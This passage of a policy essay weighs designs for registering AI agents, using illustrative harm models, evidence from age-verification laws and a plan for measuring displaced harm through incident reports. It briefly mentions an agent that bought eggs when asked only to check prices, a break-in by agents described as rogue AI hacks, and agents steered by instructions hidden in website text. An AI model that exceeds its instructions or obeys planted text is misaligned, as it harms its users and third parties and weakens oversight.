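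An exemption for low-risk actions would be harder to exploit. Unregistered agents could still read public pages, compare prices and contact government services, much as a suspended phone line in Mexico can still call emergency numbers. The hobbyist could use an unregistered agent to find the cheapest camera but would have to place the order by hand. A fraudster could use the exemption to look for targets, but shops that recognised the fraudster's agent as an agent would refuse its orders.

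## Comparing designs and measuring the result

Exempting low-risk actions is one way to narrow a registry. Lawmakers could go further and require checks only where the stakes are high, or make registration optional and reward principals who register. That leaves three broad designs to compare:

- The universal rule (A) requires every agent to register and every service to refuse the rest. The full proposal from Arbel and colleagues comes closest to this.
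- The targeted rule (B) makes only high-stakes services check, such as banks, large computing providers and sellers of synthetic DNA. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter identification for a similar list.
- The voluntary scheme (C) attaches benefits to registration, such as the legal protections that Werbach proposes or the access to large platforms in S. 5051.

### An illustrative comparison

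The formula for total harm adds the harm from uses that register, r(1 − e), to the harm from uses that move, dm. All the inputs in this table are illustrative:

| Design | Stop (s) | Register (r) | Gain in safety (e) | Move (d) | Relative harm after moving (m) | Share of former harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal rule (A) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Targeted rule (B) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
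| Voluntary scheme (C) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.50 (carry on unchanged) | 1 | 0.90 |

The universal rule stops the most uses but barely reduces harm. Registered uses still do 0.36 of the former harm, and the 30% that move do twice as much as before, which adds 0.60, for a total of 0.96. The targeted rule does better mainly because we assumed that it drives away half as many people. That assumption seems reasonable if people need a registration only to open a bank account or rent a large server, but nobody has tested it.

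The ranking depends on what people do when they won't register. If half of those who would move under the universal rule stopped instead, s would rise to 0.40 and d would fall to 0.15. Harm would drop to 0.66 of its former level, which is lower than under the targeted rule. The two rules lead to equal harm when about 41% of would-be movers stop. Even if all of them still move, the universal rule leads to less harm when m is below about 1.18, perhaps because the agents they can run themselves are bad at fraud.

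The targeted rule's 0.71 is probably too favourable, because it assumes that all the harm depends on a service that has to check. A fraudster who orders cameras with a laptop and stolen cards may never open a bank account or rent a server. If only half of the harm passed through a service that has to check, the targeted rule would leave 0.86. The targeted rule would beat the universal rule's 0.96 if more than about 14% of the harm passed through such a service, but would need about 35% to beat the voluntary scheme.

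The voluntary scheme's 0.90 is also optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that people who register cause as much harm as people who don't. Careful principals are more likely to volunteer. If the half that registers causes only 10% of the harm, the figure rises to 0.98.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The best evidence on how many people stop and how many move elsewhere comes from age checks on pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required these checks. Pornhub, the largest site, instead blocked all visitors in most of those states, while its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

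In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after. They knew where each device was even if its owner used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be elsewhere, so their data included people who got around the block.

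Large sites that complied with the law kept about 59% of the time people had spent on them, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to VPNs. Another 21% moved to sites that ignored the law, and 21% was no longer spent on either.

Suppose that, as in this study, only a fifth of those who don't register an agent stop, and the rest move. With the other inputs unchanged, the universal rule would leave 1.24 times as much harm as before. The targeted rule would leave 0.91 times as much, about the same as the voluntary scheme.

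This comparison could err in either direction. Visitors to these sites had little fear of punishment and VPNs are easy to use, so some people who kept watching might have given up a riskier activity. But a professional fraudster loses income by stopping. The researchers also measured time, not harm, so their results provide no evidence about m.

A 2007 Arizona law offers an offline example. It required employers to check new workers' legal status through E-Verify, a federal system. The Public Policy Institute of California estimates that the law reduced the state's working-age population of unauthorised immigrants by about 17%, or 92,000 people, in 2008–09. The law also pushed a substantial number into self-employment, where no employer checks. An evaluation of Arizona alone would count anyone who left for another state as a reduction, while a national evaluation would count them as having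 moved.

There is less evidence for the other inputs. Compliance rates for gun owners in New Zealand and drones in America give some idea of r, but they measure how many people register, not how much harm those people cause. Any estimate of e, the gain in safety, is close to a pure guess, because studies of registries have rarely isolated how much more careful people become after registering. Research on open-weight models suggests that m could be above 1 for ordinary fraud, but doesn't give a number.

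### Checking everywhere or in a few places

Supporters of a universal rule can argue that an agent on an unchecked server in one country can defraud shops in all the others, so its principal has to find only one careless host. In the study of adult sites, almost all the people who switched went to XVideos and XNXX. If those two had complied, most of those people would have had no convenient alternative.

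A universal rule also makes a missing registration more informative, since nearly all honest agents should have one.

But people who got around Pornhub's block accounted for almost three times as much viewing time as people who switched sites. A VPN makes a visitor look like someone the law doesn't cover, so making every site comply would not have stopped VPN users. A browser agent can similarly look like a human shopper, and making every shop check won't stop agents that do. The argument for universal coverage therefore depends on how well shops can detect agents.

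A targeted rule costs less and makes it harder for offenders to hide among ordinary users. Banks already have to identify their customers, and there are few enough large computing providers for a regulator to send test customers to all of them. A hobbyist whose agent orders groceries has nothing to register, so they have no reason to use a disguised agent or help pay to develop one. Agents that hide from checks are then more likely to belong to someone worth investigating.

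The weakness of this design is that it depends on a few gatekeepers, and banks have a poor record of spotting risky customers. It also does little about harm that doesn't involve them, such as threatening messages.

Even so, the targeted rule looks like the better first step. Across the scenarios above, it leaves between 0.71 and 0.91 of the former harm, while the universal rule leaves between 0.66 and 1.24. A government can also extend a targeted rule later if the evidence supports it, but would find it harder to undo a universal rule that had already created a market for unregistered agents.

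### A measurement plan

A government should plan the evaluation before the rule takes effect, whichever design it chooses. The table lists what to measure and which results would suggest that harm has moved.

| Part of the plan | What to record | What would signal displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All fraud, blackmail and computer break-ins, for at least a year before lawmakers announce the rule | Harm falls at services that check, but the total stays close to its earlier trend |
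| Staggered introduction | Harm at services that have started checking and at those still waiting | Harm rises at the waiting services when others start |
| Incidents traced | The share of victims' reports that lead to the right person, and the channel each agent used | Fewer incidents involve registered agents, but more involve unregistered or unknown ones |
| Time to revocation | Hours from an agent's first harmful act until shops refuse it | Revocations become faster or rarer, but victims report as much harm as before |
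| Black-market price | Prices and sales of registrations and of unregistered agents | Registrations become cheaper and fewer sell, while sales of unregistered agents grow |
| Refusals of legitimate users | Honest applicants whom the registry rejects or services turn away | Many of them keep using agents through unregistered channels |
| Review date | The same measures at dates fixed in the law | An early fall in harm shrinks or reverses by a later review |

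The baseline should end before the rule is announced because people can prepare by downloading models or registering agents to sell later. It should also include services that don't check registration. In the states where Pornhub closed over age-verification laws, time spent on it fell by 54%, but time spent on all adult sites fell by only 8%. An evaluator who looked only at Pornhub would have greatly overestimated the laws' effect.

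Evaluators should decide how they will analyse the data before they see it. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance for *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, which studied the same age-check laws using Google searches for sites that complied, sites that didn't, and VPNs. They also ran many reasonable versions of the analysis. Both steps make it harder to pick the version with the most striking result.

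#### Staggering the start

Staggering the start works best if a lottery decides which companies go first. Otherwise the early group may consist of large companies that were already reducing fraud. Under a targeted rule, the government should stagger the start among banks, because comparing banks with DNA sellers would reveal very little.

Varying the share of services that start early would also help detect displacement. Suppose that there are 100 camera shops and 100 shoe shops, each with ten frauds a year. The rule starts at 20 of the camera shops and 80 of the shoe shops, and halves fraud at all of them. If every fraud they avoid moves to a shop of the same type that doesn't check, the result is:

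| | Camera shops | Shoe shops |
|---|---|---|
| Shops that check | 20 | 80 |
| Frauds that move | 100 | 400 |
| Shops that don't check | 80 | 20 |
| Frauds at each shop that doesn't check | 11.25 | 30 |

If no fraud moved, the shops that don't check would still have ten frauds each. The difference between 11.25 and 30 would be much easier to notice than a small rise spread across every shop in the country. This comparison would miss fraudsters who switched from shops to blackmail, so the evaluators would still need the national totals.

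Estonia plans to introduce its agent code gradually too, but people will choose whether to join. If those with a code have fewer problems, it may be because they were more careful from the start. The government could learn more by inviting a random group of applicants to join a few months before the others.

#### Reading the results

The share of incidents traced should be calculated from all incidents, including those that involved no registered agent. If investigators can trace 90% of frauds by registered agents, but those agents commit only 200 of every 1,000 frauds, the registry has helped trace at most 180 of the 1,000, or 18%. A random sample of victims' reports would give a fairer estimate than the cases the registry's operator chooses to publicise.

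Revocation times need the same care, because measuring them from a shop's complaint can make the registry look quick even when the fraud went unnoticed for weeks. In his summary of the AI AGENT Act, Senator Mark Warner (2026) promises a registry that can "quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust". The Federal Trade Commission could show whether the registry does this by publishing the typical time from first harm to refusal and how often a revoked principal returns under another name.

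The black-market price of a registration is hard to interpret without sales figures. A fall could mean that false identities have become easier to get, in which case fraudsters will buy more of them. If sales fall too, fraudsters have probably either stopped committing fraud or found an unregistered channel. The amount of fraud that victims report should help to distinguish these explanations. COTSI's index for phone verifications could serve as a model, though the stock on offer is only a rough guide to sales.

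Refusals are hard to count because many honest people never apply or don't appeal. A regulator could send test applicants with unusual but genuine documents to the registry, and test agents with valid registrations to shops. It could also survey people who gave up and ask what they did next. It should also consider the burden on gatekeepers. The official E-Verify evaluation in Arizona, for example, covered both the burden on employers and the effect on employment.

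A single review would probably come too early or too late. Brown and colleagues found that people's responses settled within about a week and remained stable for the eight weeks of the study, but the worst effects of the change to OxyContin took several years to appear, as suppliers adapted. A review after one year could examine costs and refusals, and another after three or four years could assess whether harm had fallen.

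The law should also state in advance what would count as failure. For instance, the duty to refuse unregistered agents could lapse unless total harm after four years is at least 10% below the evaluation's estimate of harm without the rule. Without such a threshold, the registry's operator could point to the number of agents registered and ask for more time.

### What incident reports could supply

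Governments already collect some reports of harm by AI systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws creates an agent registry, but the incident reports could help evaluate one.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

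That leaves out most of what an evaluator would need, such as whether an agent was registered and how anyone identified its principal. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the individual reports. From January 2027 the state must produce a yearly summary, but its anonymised totals will probably be too general to show harm moving from one channel to another.

SB 53 can also miss important incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't apply to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this gap a mistake. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, calls on California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

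Incident reporting in California may soon expand. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations for wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Shutdown orders would provide data on how quickly a developer can stop its own agents, but no data on copies of a model that other people had downloaded.

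#### Public databases and company reports

The United States had no central database of AI incidents as of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). H.R. 9333, a bill described on the House Science Committee website, would create one, but reporting would be voluntary. People who avoid a registry are unlikely to volunteer reports about their agents, so the database would be weakest at recording harm that had moved outside the registry.

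The international incident database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded almost 50% more incidents in October 2025 than in April. This could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the database for lacking a proper system for classifying incidents. Without one, an evaluator can't easily separate incidents involving agents from those involving chatbots.

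Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* is more specific. It covers only agents and records how much autonomy they had, whether anyone was harmed and how the incident came to light. But it relies on published cases and doesn't record how many agents are in use. The company, which sells AI security, warns that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

A rise in incidents is hard to interpret unless evaluators know how many agents are in use. Sean McGregor, who launched another incident database, compares AI with aviation, where governments can calculate how safe flying is per mile. The equivalent for agents might be frauds per million purchases. An agent registry could supply the number of purchases made by registered agents, but evaluators would have to estimate how many unregistered agents made.

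Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on misuse, successful attempts to get past safeguards, and incidents reported to the police. The cards would help track harm done through hosted models. If the misuse reported on the cards fell after a registry started but victims reported as much fraud as before, criminals might have switched to models they run themselves.

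Minor errors also matter, because they are the best way to measure e. Bloomberg Government describes an agent that bought eggs when its user had asked it only to check prices. No developer would have to report that as a critical incident, yet registration is supposed to make principals more careful about such mistakes. The Future Society, a nonprofit, suggests mandatory reports for the most serious events, such as deaths, and voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that broad requirements could produce a lot of useless information, as bank reporting often does.

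A useful report also has to explain why an agent went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tracing each incident through a chain of causes, including how developers trained the agent and the conditions it worked in. If an agent bought the eggs because its user's instructions were unclear, a more careful principal could have prevented the error. If the agent was manipulated by instructions hidden in a website's text, the principal might have been unable to prevent the error, and registering would not have made the agent safer.

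Most of these schemes depend on developers or journalists, who are least likely to learn about an agent that someone runs at home. Victims notice a loss no matter who ran the agent, and they already report stolen cards to banks and blackmail to the police. Banks and police could fill the gap with little effort by also asking whether an agent seemed to be involved, whether it showed a registration, and whether the record led to the person responsible. Many victims won't know whether an agent was involved, so the form should let them say so, and evaluators should count those cases separately instead of assuming that there was no agent.
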